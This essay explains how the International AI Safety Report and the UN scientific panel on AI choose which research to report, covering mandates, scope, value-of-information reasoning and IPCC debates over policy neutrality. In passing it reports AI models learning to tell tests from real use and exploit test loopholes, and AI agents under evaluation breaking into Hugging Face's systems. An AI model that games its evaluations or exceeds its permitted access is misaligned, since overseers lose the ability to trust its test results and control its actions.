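# How scientific assessments select policy-relevant findings from the AI literature

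## What scientific assessments of AI are and how they are made

A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts judge and summarise existing research for decision-makers, without doing new studies. Governments have long used assessments of climate change and biodiversity, and since 2023 they have set up two large ones on artificial intelligence (AI). One is the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which grew out of a summit in Britain. The other comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed. Both groups select a small part of a research literature far too large for any official to read, so what ministers learn about AI depends a good deal on the experts' choices.

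Assessments are easily confused with similar documents, such as the systematic reviews that are standard in medical research. A systematic review addresses one narrow question, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure. The reviewers decide in advance where to search and which studies to include, then report every study that meets their criteria. A second team following the same protocol should find the same studies. An assessment covers dozens of questions and relies on its authors' judgement about which of them matter, so a second team could write a noticeably different report without either team having made a mistake.

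A government strategy sets out what a government means to do. A scientific assessment is usually described as policy-relevant (it bears on a decision a government could take) but not policy-prescriptive (it does not tell the government which decision to take). A company's safety report, often called a system card, presents new findings from a developer's tests on its own model, and the developer has a product to sell. Assessments use system cards and other existing documents as sources. The latest Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites several systematic reviews on AI literacy.

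### The Safety Report and the UN Panel

The Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. According to the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the countries present, the European Union and the UN agreed there to support an international scientific report on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired the project from the start. The British government publishes the report and shares the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

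The interim edition appeared in May 2024, six months after the summit, with 75 contributing experts. The first full edition followed in January 2025, in time for the AI Action Summit in France, according to *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, a web page of Britain's science and technology department (DSIT). The second full edition came out in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, with over 100 experts involved and advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The team also narrowed its focus to what it calls emerging risks, those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the 2025 edition had covered. Bengio and colleagues say they did this partly to complement the work of others, including the new UN Panel.

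That Panel was set up more slowly, through diplomacy. An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General proposed it in 2024, and member states took up the idea that year in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* gives the later dates. The General Assembly created the Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, through resolution 79/325. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and the Assembly appointed 40 of them in February 2026. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected two co-chairs: Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, and Bengio, who helps to lead both assessments.

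The members then had about three months, during which they met in person once, for three days, and held over 60 virtual meetings. On 1 July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report and announced a first comprehensive one for 2027. Governments discussed the preliminary report in Geneva the following week, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that the same resolution had created. The next annual report is to inform the second Dialogue, which will be in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Panel's *Preliminary Report*.

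Between annual reports, the Panel can issue thematic briefs. It announced the first on 21 September 2026, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The brief covered an incident from that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Such briefs let the Panel publish findings it considers urgent without waiting for the next annual report.

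Both groups concentrate on general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Under the definition Bengio gave in 2024, a model counts if it can perform many kinds of task or can be adapted to do so. A system is a finished product built around a model, such as the ChatGPT app, which uses one of OpenAI's models. It counts if its model is general-purpose or derives from one that is. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one task or a few very similar ones. General-purpose AI is also different from artificial general intelligence, a possible future system that equals or surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks.

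The variety may lie within a single field, which is why the 2026 edition of the Safety Report lists AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, alongside chatbots, image generators and software for robots. The UN Panel uses nearly the same definition and focuses mainly on general-purpose AI, but it gives more attention to narrow systems. For example, it cites two studies of software that screens patients for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, which is outside the Safety Report's scope.

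The usual model for both bodies is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded in 1988. Its authors are volunteer scientists who assess published research in three working groups, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on ways of cutting emissions. They use fixed terms to express confidence and likelihood in their findings. Experts and governments comment on successive drafts, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The 2021 volume on physical science had 234 authors, cited over 14,000 references and drew about 78,000 review comments. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, cites the climate and biodiversity bodies as precedents in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape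 Global Governance*. Oweke argues that such bodies can move governments to act together as long as they balance scientific credibility against political legitimacy, and that they decline when they lose that balance. The AI bodies have likewise promised not to prescribe policy, but they have not adopted line-by-line approval. They could hardly adopt the IPCC's timetable either, since each cycle takes five to seven years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed.

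### How much the authors leave out

The 2026 Safety Report lists 1,451 references. The UN Panel's list has 386 entries, but several works appear more than once (one experiment on generative AI and productivity is both number 56 and number 87). By comparison, the 2025 edition of Stanford University's yearly AI Index counted more than 242,000 AI publications for 2023 alone. The number kept growing, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the next edition by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI.

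Even if every reference in the Safety Report were an AI paper from that year, the report would have cited only about one in 170 of the year's AI papers. For the UN Panel, the figure would be about one in 630. The true shares are smaller because both reference lists span many years and include many works that are not AI research, such as an article on contact tracing for COVID-19 in the Safety Report. A low share doesn't show that the experts chose badly, since they read more than they cite, one survey article can cover a hundred studies, and much of what AI researchers publish is engineering detail of no use to a government. But it does mean that the assessments depend heavily on how the experts choose.

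### Five points at which a finding can drop out

Findings are selected in stages: someone sets the mandate and scope, the authors search for sources and decide which to include, they weigh the evidence, reviewers comment on drafts, and a few people write the summary. Suppose, as an invented example, that three researchers at a university in Nairobi post a paper online in November 2025. They asked a popular chatbot 600 medical questions, half in English and half in Swahili, and had doctors grade the answers. The doctors found dangerous advice in 4% of the English answers and 11% of the Swahili ones.

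An assessment's mandate and scope apply before anyone reads the paper. The UN Panel may look at opportunities, risks and impacts of AI anywhere outside the military domain, so the paper fits easily. Whether it fits the 2026 Safety Report depends on how one interprets the result. A chatbot is general-purpose AI, and bad medical advice belongs under reliability, which has its own section. The gap between the languages is harder to place. As unfair treatment, it comes close to bias, which the team had dropped. It could still be included under capabilities, because that chapter opens by noting that current systems do worse in languages that are rare in their training data. The same 11% would then count as a limit of the technology rather than a harm to Swahili speakers.

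Next, someone on the writing team has to find the paper and decide that it is good enough. Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence published before December 2025, so a paper published in November was eligible, but six weeks later it would have had to wait for another edition. In the interim edition, Bengio accepted sources that had not been peer reviewed and listed six marks of a high-quality source: an original contribution, proper engagement with earlier work, a fair discussion of objections, a clear account and critical discussion of methods, an open statement of their limitations, and influence in the scientific community. The Nairobi team can achieve the first five by working carefully, but it can't control the sixth, and a paper a few weeks old can hardly have influenced the field yet.

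Once the paper is admitted, the authors compare it with whatever else they know about chatbots and medicine and decide what the whole body of work supports. They may give the paper its own sentence, cite it as one number in a long bracket, or decide that the evidence is too thin and list the topic as a gap. The UN Panel's preliminary report has examples of all three. It cites nine references in a single bracket for its statement that AI companions bring benefits but also risks of dependency and manipulation, and describes none of them. It gives more space to a study of machine translation in healthcare, recounting its findings on Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The software translated smallpox as syphilis, and intravenous antibiotics as intravenous insecticides. I would guess that the Nairobi paper's chances of being described depend as much on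 one memorable error as on its percentages.

Review can still change an assessment's findings. For the Safety Report, outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the government-nominated Expert Advisory Panel, senior researchers, and people from industry and civil society, and the writers incorporate comments where they think it appropriate. For example, someone from the chatbot's developer might object that the researchers tested a version no longer on sale, or an adviser from an East African government might ask the writers to restore the Swahili figure. The UN Panel had less time for outside review, and it describes its preliminary report as a foundation for wider consultation later. Its members agreed to a broad consensus, but none had to endorse every point.

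The largest cut comes last, when the chapters are condensed into an executive summary. In the 2026 Safety Report, about 130 pages of chapters are reduced to three, and the summary from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is equally short. A few individual results are still reported separately. For example, the Safety Report's summary has a sentence on a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The Nairobi paper would more likely be covered only by that summary's general statement that AI systems sometimes fail by "giving misleading advice", with no mention of Swahili and no number. Similarly, the closest the UN Panel's summary comes to the real study of Tigrinya is half a clause about the difficulty of "obtaining strong performance across human languages and cultures". Many readers will see only that clause, because the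 Panel's website offers the summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French.

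## What makes a finding policy-relevant

Both groups of experts promise to be policy-relevant. But nearly any finding about AI bears on some government's decision, so they need a stricter definition of "policy-relevant" to choose among hundreds of thousands of papers.

The usual starting point is research on environmental advice. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) examines water management in the United States, North Atlantic fisheries, international agricultural research and El Niño forecasting. It argues that decision-makers use scientific information only if they find it salient, credible and legitimate. Information is salient if it is relevant to their choices, credible if they think it meets scientific and technical standards, and legitimate if they think the process behind it was unbiased and took fair account of their values and concerns.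 An article from the same project, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), concludes that efforts to put science to use are more likely to work when they improve all three at once.

A report can be credible without being salient. Cash and colleagues give the example of the Global Biodiversity Assessment, whose main audience was the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity. Those governments largely ignored it because the assessors had asked questions that didn't interest them. Similarly, an accurate forecast of how much rain will fall this season is little help to a farmer who needs to know when the rain will start.

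AI companies' tests of their own models often have the opposite problem. Whether a new model could help someone build a weapon matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to restrict it. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that developers largely design the safety tests themselves, and that government experts mostly see the test data developers choose to share. An official could therefore reasonably doubt a result that suggests a model is safe.

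Information can also be salient and credible but lack legitimacy. In the early years of the IPCC, participants from developing countries questioned the shortage of scientists and perspectives from their countries. They could object to who had chosen the reports' questions even if they accepted every measurement.

All three attributes are matters of judgement, so the US Congress and farmers in Zimbabwe may judge the same report differently. Trying to improve one attribute can also damage another. If officials help to choose the questions, the answers are more likely to be useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has biased the science. Pearce (2017) lists this conflict between scientific disinterestedness and policy relevance as one of three trade-offs in climate advice. One way to manage it is to separate setting the agenda from doing the analysis. For the US National Assessment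 of Climate Change, regional groups of interested people helped to set the agenda before experts did the analysis.

### Whether a finding could change a decision

Salience is the closest of the three to policy relevance, but its definition doesn't include a way to compare two salient findings. Decision theory can be used to compare them. A finding is relevant to a particular decision-maker if it could change what that person does, and its value is how much it improves the expected result.

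Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 0.10 probability that a type of AI system will cause an accident costing $100 million. A testing rule would cost $15 million and would certainly prevent the accident. Without the rule, the expected cost is 0.10 × $100 million = $10 million, which is less than the cost of the rule, so the regulator doesn't adopt it. The rule would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 15/100, or 0.15.

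Suppose a planned study has a 0.2 chance of raising the regulator's estimate to 0.30 and a 0.8 chance of lowering it to 0.05. (The average of the two is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10, which is the current estimate. If the average were different, the regulator should already have changed its estimate.) At 0.30, the regulator adopts the rule and pays 15 instead of facing an expected loss of 30. At 0.05, it does not adopt the rule and faces an expected loss of 5. The expected cost with the study is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Without the study it was 10, so the study is worth 3.

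Let p be the current probability of the harm, H the cost of the harm and R the cost of the rule. The regulator expects to pay or lose the smaller of pH and R. The value of a study is that amount minus the average of the smaller of p′H and R, where p′ is the probability after the study and the average covers each value p′ might take.

A study that could only move the estimate to 0.08 or 0.12 would be worth nothing to this regulator, however well the researchers did it. Both figures are below 0.15, so the regulator would do the same thing either way.

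The value also differs between governments. The governments in this table all start with an estimate of 0.10 and are waiting for the study that will raise it to 0.30 or lower it to 0.05.

| Government | Cost of accident | Cost of rule | Choice before the study | Choice at 0.30 | Choice at 0.05 | Value of study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original regulator | 100 | 15 | No rule | Rule | No rule | 3 |
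| One with an expensive rule | 100 | 40 | No rule | No rule | No rule | 0 |
| One with a cheap rule | 100 | 4 | Rule | Rule | Rule | 0 |
| One that fears the accident more | 200 | 15 | Rule | Rule | No rule | 4 |

In a country with few qualified testers, the rule might cost 40, and even a 30% risk would not justify it. Where it costs only 4, the government adopts it at once and no result would change its mind. The government that counts the accident as twice as bad also has the rule already, but its reason for valuing the study is the opposite of the original regulator's, because reassuring results would let it drop the rule. Whether a finding is policy-relevant therefore depends on the decision-maker's options and values.

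This is awkward for the UN Panel, which writes for 193 governments. It reports that young American workers in occupations exposed to AI have seen relative employment declines of roughly 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The Panel takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. A labour ministry in Kenya can't tell from this which country its labour market will resemble, and the Panel acknowledges that economic studies over-represent advanced economies, large firms and formal work. *The curatorial view of assessment and the ethics of scientific advice* (Elabbar, 2023) treats this kind of problem as one of justice. On this view, advisers who choose what to include should consider how fairly they distribute useful knowledge, as well as whether they leave policymakers free to decide.

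Governments also need to know whether their remedies work. If the testing rule prevented only half the accidents, then at a probability of 0.30 it would cost 15 and save an expected 15. The original regulator would gain nothing by adopting it, so the value of the study would fall from 3 to zero. Evidence about remedies can thus determine whether evidence about risks is useful. The UN Panel found over 40 types of governance instrument for AI, but says they rarely measure real-world effectiveness.

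An author who tested every paper separately would leave out too much. A study that raises the original regulator's estimate from 0.10 to 0.12 does not change the regulator's decision by itself. But if two more independent studies of the same strength support the same conclusion, the estimate reaches about 0.17 and the regulator adopts the rule. This is a good reason to have assessments, since few officials would collect and combine three papers that are unimportant individually.

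The author also has to apply the test before looking at the results. If the study lowers the estimate to 0.05, the regulator, who had no rule, still doesn't want one, so the author might leave the study out as irrelevant. If the estimate had risen to 0.30, the same author would have put the study in the summary. An assessment compiled this way would be full of alarming results even if, as in the example, four studies out of five were reassuring. For readers who already had strict rules, the bias would be toward reassuring results. It is safer to choose the questions whose answers could change a decision, and then report the answers whatever they are.

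In the example, the regulator already knows about both the accident and the rule. A finding can also be relevant because it alerts a government to a danger or an option it had never considered. Cash and colleagues warn that information can fail to influence anyone because it arrives before the problem is on the agenda. The 2026 Safety Report accepts some of that risk by concentrating on emerging risks. A minister may have no decision to make this year about AI systems that escape human control, but may need several years' notice to hire people who could advise on such a decision.

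### Relevance without prescription

If the best findings are those that could change a decision, it may seem a short step to telling governments what to decide. In the example, "the probability of an accident is 0.30" is a relevant finding and "adopt the rule" is a prescription. To get from one to the other, someone has to say how bad the accident would be and what the rule would cost, including costs that people value differently, such as delays to useful products. An adviser can leave those judgements to the government and still be useful, for instance by saying that the rule is worth its cost for anyone who counts the accident as worse than 50. (At 0.30, an accident costing 50 has an expected cost of 15, the price of the rule.)

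The Panel that produced the UN report had promised not to prescribe policy, but politicians are free to do so. At the report's launch, Secretary-General António Guterres, whose job includes prescribing action, told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026).

The distinction comes from the IPCC, which describes its work as policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive. At first, governments also used the IPCC to debate what to do about climate change. Several developing countries were uneasy about this because scientists from rich countries greatly outnumbered their own. In 1990 governments set up a separate committee to negotiate the climate treaty, and the IPCC increasingly presented itself as a purely scientific body.

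Reviewers and governments have disputed where this boundary lies ever since. In 2001 IPCC authors published the "burning embers" chart, which used blurred bands of colour to show how serious various impacts would become as the world warmed. They wanted to help governments judge what would count as dangerous interference with the climate, which the treaty commits them to prevent. A reviewer for the US government thought the chart came too close to prescribing policy, while other reviewers thought it set the danger point too high. A draft of a later version dealt more directly with the 1.5 °C and 2 °C targets that governments were discussing. Britain, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing the draft's dotted lines so that the chart would appear scientifically neutral. But showing how a finding relates to a target under discussion makes the finding more useful to governments without telling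 them to adopt the target.

Much of the trouble comes from the word "neutral". The philosophers Brown and Havstad, in *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, argue that a public institution like science has to trade some autonomy for authority, and that people on both sides of the climate debate have lost sight of this. In other work they call the IPCC's claim to neutrality extremely misleading. The case against the claim has four premises:

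1. An assessment is policy-relevant only if it could change which option a government chooses.
2. Its authors have to decide which questions, options and findings to include, and the evidence alone does not settle this for them.
3. Some of these decisions make certain policy options look better and others look worse.
4. Authors whose decisions make some options look better than others are not neutral between those options.

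A relevant assessment is therefore not policy-neutral. That doesn't make it prescriptive, because it can influence a choice without recommending anything.

The first premise is close to a definition. The second is hard to deny for the AI assessments, which cite so little of the literature. The fourth is weaker, because "neutral" can describe either a procedure or its effect. A football referee who awards a penalty helps one team, but we call her neutral if she would have awarded it to either. Authors could likewise select findings neutrally even though their report favours one side. Brown and Havstad themselves think the word has a defensible reading. But a referee applies rules that both teams have seen, so authors who want the same defence need to publish their selection rules and follow them even when the results are unwelcome.

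Many scientists want more than a fair procedure. In *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?*, Gundersen interviewed climate scientists who had written for the IPCC and found that they subscribed to the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should not influence what scientists conclude. The philosopher Gregor Betz has defended this ideal using the IPCC as his example, and a reply, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that his defence fails. Their dispute is largely about how much evidence is enough to accept a claim. The case against neutrality would hold even if every claim were free of values, because authors would still have to choose among the claims.

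The political scientist Roger Pielke offers a way to weaken the second premise, by letting users choose the questions. In *to assess or to advocate*, he says that a neutral IPCC would act as a "science arbiter" on empirical matters, finding out what policymakers want to know and answering the questions that science can answer, typically about trends, causes and projections. On questions of policy, Pielke is known for recommending the role of honest broker, who sets out or expands a range of options and leaves the choice to others, whereas an issue advocate argues for one option.

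This makes the selection easier to defend, but somebody still has to make it. Policymakers disagree about what they want to know, and only some of them get to set the questions. For its 2001 report, the IPCC similarly built its synthesis around "policy-relevant scientific questions", but only a few governments helped define them. An honest broker likewise can't present every conceivable option and has to leave out those that look hopeless. That judgement may well be correct, but it is one of the most powerful an adviser makes.

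Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch accept that facts and values are entangled in assessments. They want assessors to work like map-makers, laying out several routes to a goal such as limiting warming to 2 °C, with the costs, side effects and value assumptions of each. Governments could then choose a route, or reconsider the goal if every route looks too unpleasant. *Climate science advice and values*, a thesis on this model, argues that scientists still make value judgements even if governments make the final choice, because scientists have to weigh the consequences of error when they draw the map.

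There is some evidence that a map can steer people. Many of the low-emission scenarios in the IPCC's fifth assessment (2014) relied on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, which means growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. Nobody had shown that this would work on the scale the scenarios required. The IPCC didn't recommend it, but it has since appeared in several national plans and scenarios. The researchers Silke Beck and Jeroen Oomen say that the IPCC had become a "corridor-maker", because it narrowed people's ideas about which routes were possible. Mercure, Barker and Salas, in *The role of the IPCC in assessing actionable evidence for climate policymaking*, likewise find the scenario process implicitly prescriptive. They add that the reports contain little analysis of how to design climate policies, which leaves governments short of practical help.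 This doesn't prove that the scenarios caused the plans, since governments trying to meet a difficult target might have found bioenergy anyway. But it does make the third premise plausible, and it means that avoiding the word "should" isn't enough to avoid prescribing.

### Two sentences from the UN report

The map-making model suggests checking a sentence in an assessment by rewriting it as "if you want X, then Y" and seeing whether a government could reject the goal and still accept the claim. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that wider access to computing power, support for regional development and investment in more languages would reduce the dependence of countries that are behind in AI. This claim passes the check because a government that doesn't mind being dependent can accept it without acting on it.

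Two sentences from the governance section do less well. In one, the Panel writes that governing AI in a balanced way "would draw on a wide instrument spectrum", meaning hard law, such as binding legislation, combined with soft law, such as voluntary commitments and technical standards. Although the verb is conditional, "balanced" implies approval, since hardly any minister wants an unbalanced approach. The Panel cites no study for the sentence, and in the next point it says that current instruments are fragmented and insufficient. It doesn't say what mixing them would achieve, or compare countries that rely on a mixture with countries that rely mainly on law. So the sentence is mildly prescriptive and, by the decision test, barely relevant, because a government choosing between a statute and a voluntary code would learn that the Panel favours using both but not what effect either would have.

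The other sentence is about where AI developers, governments and scientists should talk to one another. The Panel calls platforms for such dialogue "critical", lists about a dozen existing venues (including the AI summits, the OECD's partnership on AI and the standards bodies) and describes each as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It then calls a UN-based platform "one promising option". Taken alone, an honest broker could have written that phrase, because it presents the platform as one of several options and doesn't tell anyone to choose it. In context it reads more like a recommendation, because the Panel has already said that "more sustained processes are needed" and found fault with all the alternatives, but has mentioned no drawback of a UN platform, such as the slowness of negotiations among 193 members.

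The choice of forum also depends on values. The Panel argues for the UN on the grounds that it would include everyone continuously. A government that cares more about quick agreement among the few countries that build advanced models could accept every fact in the passage and still prefer a smaller forum. The Panel's members serve in a personal capacity and may be right about the UN, but the General Assembly appointed them, which gives readers another reason to want the alternatives set out in full. The Panel could have compared the venues on membership, speed, cost and past results.

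A few prescriptive sentences in a long report are a small fault, and an assessment with no evaluative words would be hard to read. Some evaluations are also useful. After describing errors in the machine translation of medical advice, the Panel concludes that AI systems "are not ready for use in high-stakes settings" unless someone has adapted, constrained and tested them for the language and culture concerned. "Not ready" implies a view about how many errors are tolerable, but most health ministries would share it, and those that don't can use the examples to judge for themselves. Readers have no comparable examples to check for the sentence about a balanced approach.

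### Signalling relevance in the Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus

Bengio and colleagues state that they make no specific policy recommendations, and that government-nominated advisers gave only technical feedback. They still want officials to see why each topic matters, so each section of the 2026 Safety Report includes a part on the challenges its topic raises for policymakers. Describing challenges lets the writers identify a coming decision and explain what makes it hard without recommending what to do.

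For example, one of the main developments they report is that AI models have become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. This matters for any rule that relies on testing before release, like the one in the worked example, because it affects how much harm the rule would prevent. A government might respond by paying for better tests, monitoring models after release or restricting them regardless of their scores. The finding is relevant to all of these choices but doesn't establish which is best.

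According to the Safety Report's summary, governments asked for the report so that institutions could act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of the risks, which are H and p in the worked example. Governments disagree more about the other quantities, as the forewords to the 2026 edition illustrate. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, writes about building trust and enabling adoption. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, says that for India and the global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and he calls fair access to computing power and data essential. Both ministers welcome the findings but would use them for different decisions.

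Scientists who want to influence what researchers study next face the same problem. In May 2026 the Singaporean government brought together experts from AI companies, universities, government safety institutes and civil society to agree on priorities for technical research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) resulted from this meeting and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It is a research agenda rather than a scientific assessment, and the organisers describe it as a complement to the Safety Report.

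Casper and Mindermann arrange the main report in an order that suits engineers: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them once they are in use, and making society more resilient when they fail. A government department is more likely to be responsible for child protection or cybersecurity than for "verification", so a note for policymakers sorts the same research by policy area. The areas are cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, openly released models, and loss of control. Each heading covers what is at stake, the most urgent research, and the numbers of the relevant technical sections. Research on openly released models, for example, also appears under cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, and child safety. Officials in those fields can therefore find it without knowing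 terms such as "tamper-resistant unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model so that others can't easily train it back in.

Sorting the research this way also helps show where more of it would change little. On child safety and image-based abuse, the writers say the science is comparatively mature, and the main obstacles are getting companies to agree on and adopt standards, and making safeguards that people can't easily remove. Another paper on detection may be as little use to a ministry that already knows which detection tools work as the study that moved the estimate between 0.08 and 0.12. The ministry would learn more from evidence on how to get companies to use the tools.

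The Singapore Consensus describes itself as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document". That is true of most of the technical sections, but the executive summary says that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers, and that robust standards and policy frameworks must accompany scientific progress. Even the list of priorities is partly prescriptive, because it is intended to inform research funding, and how a government spends its research budget is a policy decision. This is at least done openly, since readers expect a list of priorities to contain recommendations.

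## How a mandate limits what a report covers

Before they read the literature, an assessment's authors agree on its scope, which is the set of technologies, harms and questions it will cover. A finding outside that scope cannot appear in the assessment, even if it bears directly on a government's decision. Scope rules exclude strong and weak studies alike, usually without anyone reading them, whereas an author who thinks a study is weak has to read it first, and a colleague can dispute that judgment.

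### Who decides the scope

The Safety Report's scope goes back to a loosely worded joint statement that 28 countries and the European Union agreed in November 2023, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of risks at the "frontier" of AI. By this they meant the most capable general-purpose models, plus "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm and was at least as capable as the most advanced models of the day. But they also called fairness, bias, privacy, human rights and several other concerns "critically important".

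A chair could use this statement to justify either a broad or a narrow report, and Bengio has now produced both. The first two editions had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as well as on misuse and loss of control. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues quote the passage about the frontier to explain why they concentrate on emerging risks. None of the three editions covers the narrow AI that the governments included in their definition.

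Other people have influenced the report's scope. Bengio thanked the government-nominated Expert Advisory Panel for initially shaping the scope of the interim edition. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, left the scope of any later editions undecided. The scope was narrowed in 2026 after "extensive consultation", according to the chair's foreword, which doesn't name the people consulted.

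The UN Panel has less freedom because governments set its scope in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). They gave the Panel a very broad mandate to assess research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, but limited it to the non-military domain.

Negotiators at the UN General Assembly tightened the Panel's restriction to non-military AI over successive drafts. In the second revision, the words "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact. Under the third, which the Assembly had before it in June 2025, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. By 17 July, negotiators had changed the text so that the Panel's activities were "limited to" the non-military domain, and the Assembly adopted that wording in August. Under the second revision, the Panel could have assessed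 military AI and argued that nothing in the text forbade it.

The resolution excludes military AI in its preamble, which gives background, rather than in the numbered paragraphs that create the Panel and set its tasks. The Panel still treats this limit as binding. A separate UN General Assembly resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, covers military AI and excludes the civilian domain.

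Bengio's team can change the scope of its report between editions, but the UN Panel has to wait for the General Assembly, which may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference during a review of the Compact at the session that begins in September 2027.

### The four mandates compared

| Report | Technology | What the authors assess | What they leave out | Reasons they give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Safety Report, May 2024 | General-purpose AI as capable as the best of the day | Risks, and technical ways to reduce them | Narrow AI, military uses such as autonomous weapons, a full assessment of benefits, policy options | Little time to write; fastest progress and least-studied risks in general-purpose AI; other forums cover military uses |
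| Safety Report, January 2025 | The same | The same, plus the effect of openly released models on risks | The same | The same, except lack of time |
| Safety Report, February 2026 | General-purpose AI | Emerging risks, and ways to manage them | Bias, environment, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered | High uncertainty at the frontier; a wish to complement broader assessments such as the UN Panel's |
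| UN Panel's preliminary report, July 2026 | Mainly general-purpose AI, with some narrow AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts | Military AI, including the military side of chemical and biological risks | The limit in resolution 79/325 |

Lack of time was a good reason to leave out narrow AI in 2024, when the writers had six months. By January 2025 they had had more than a year. That reason no longer appears in the text, but narrow AI is still excluded. However, Bengio used evidence about narrow systems throughout both editions where it helped to explain a risk.

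Bengio mentions the military exclusion in those editions in a passage about narrow AI, with autonomous weapons as the example. Read strictly, the exclusion doesn't cover an army's use of a general-purpose model to plan operations, but neither edition has a section on such uses.

Leaving out benefits has a larger effect on the advice a government receives. The regulator in the testing-rule example had to weigh the risk of an accident against the drawbacks of the rule. A report that assesses only risks provides little information about those drawbacks, including any delay to useful products.

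Benefits and risks can also appear in the same experiment. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a trial in Türkiye with nearly a thousand secondary school students, some of whom practised mathematics with AI. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but underperformed when the researchers tested them later. Those with a tutoring system that gave hints and step-by-step guidance did 127% better in practice, and the later harm was smaller. The harm from the ordinary chatbot would fit the Safety Report's section on human autonomy, which covers weakened critical thinking. The gain from the tutoring system is a benefit, so it would not fit there, although it may be more useful to an education ministry deciding what to buy.

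The 2026 edition's scope is harder to apply than those of its predecessors. The team focused on the frontier partly to help where scientific understanding is thinnest. Yet it kept a section on scams and fake intimate images, which people can make with models well behind the frontier and which the team itself describes as well documented. One reason to keep it is that data on how common and how severe the fakes are remain limited. The team dropped the environmental effects of data centres, even though these grow as companies train larger models. A reason to omit them is that they depend on how much computing people do rather than on what the models can do. But a different team could have applied the same definition and chosen different topics.

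The 2026 edition also omits more than the team lists. A footnote gives the four topics in the table as examples of issues that only the 2025 edition addressed. The two tables of contents show that the 2026 edition dropped separate sections on market concentration and on the global divide in AI research and development as well. In the foreword to the 2026 edition, India's minister Ashwini Vaishnaw includes concentration of power among the challenges the report reviews, but the report has no separate section on it.

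### Hard cases at the boundary

AlphaFold 3 works only with biological molecules, but Bengio and colleagues count models of this kind as general-purpose because scientists can adapt them to many tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind to them, and designing cyclic peptides (ring-shaped chains of amino acids). This is a sensible choice for a report on risks, because a tool that helps design molecules could matter for biological weapons, and a stricter definition would have excluded it. The UN Panel, which has a wider mandate, uses AlphaFold as a leading example of a benefit, citing its predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins and the over 3 million researchers who use them.

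A test based on adaptability gives odd results when two products do the same job. Two companies might sell software that ranks job applicants, and both products might rank women lower than equally qualified men. One company trained a small model from scratch on old hiring records, and the other adapted a large language model. Under the 2025 rules, the first product is narrow AI and the second is general-purpose, because a general-purpose model keeps that status even after someone adapts it to a narrower set of tasks. The 2025 edition therefore covers only the second product, in its section on bias. A rejected applicant couldn't tell which product had ranked her, and a law against discrimination in hiring would normally apply to both.

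The second product uses a technology that the 2026 edition covers, but its harm is outside the edition's scope. The team could still mention it under reliability, as software that makes errors, or under human autonomy, as a case of recruiters trusting a machine too much, but neither heading is about unfairness.

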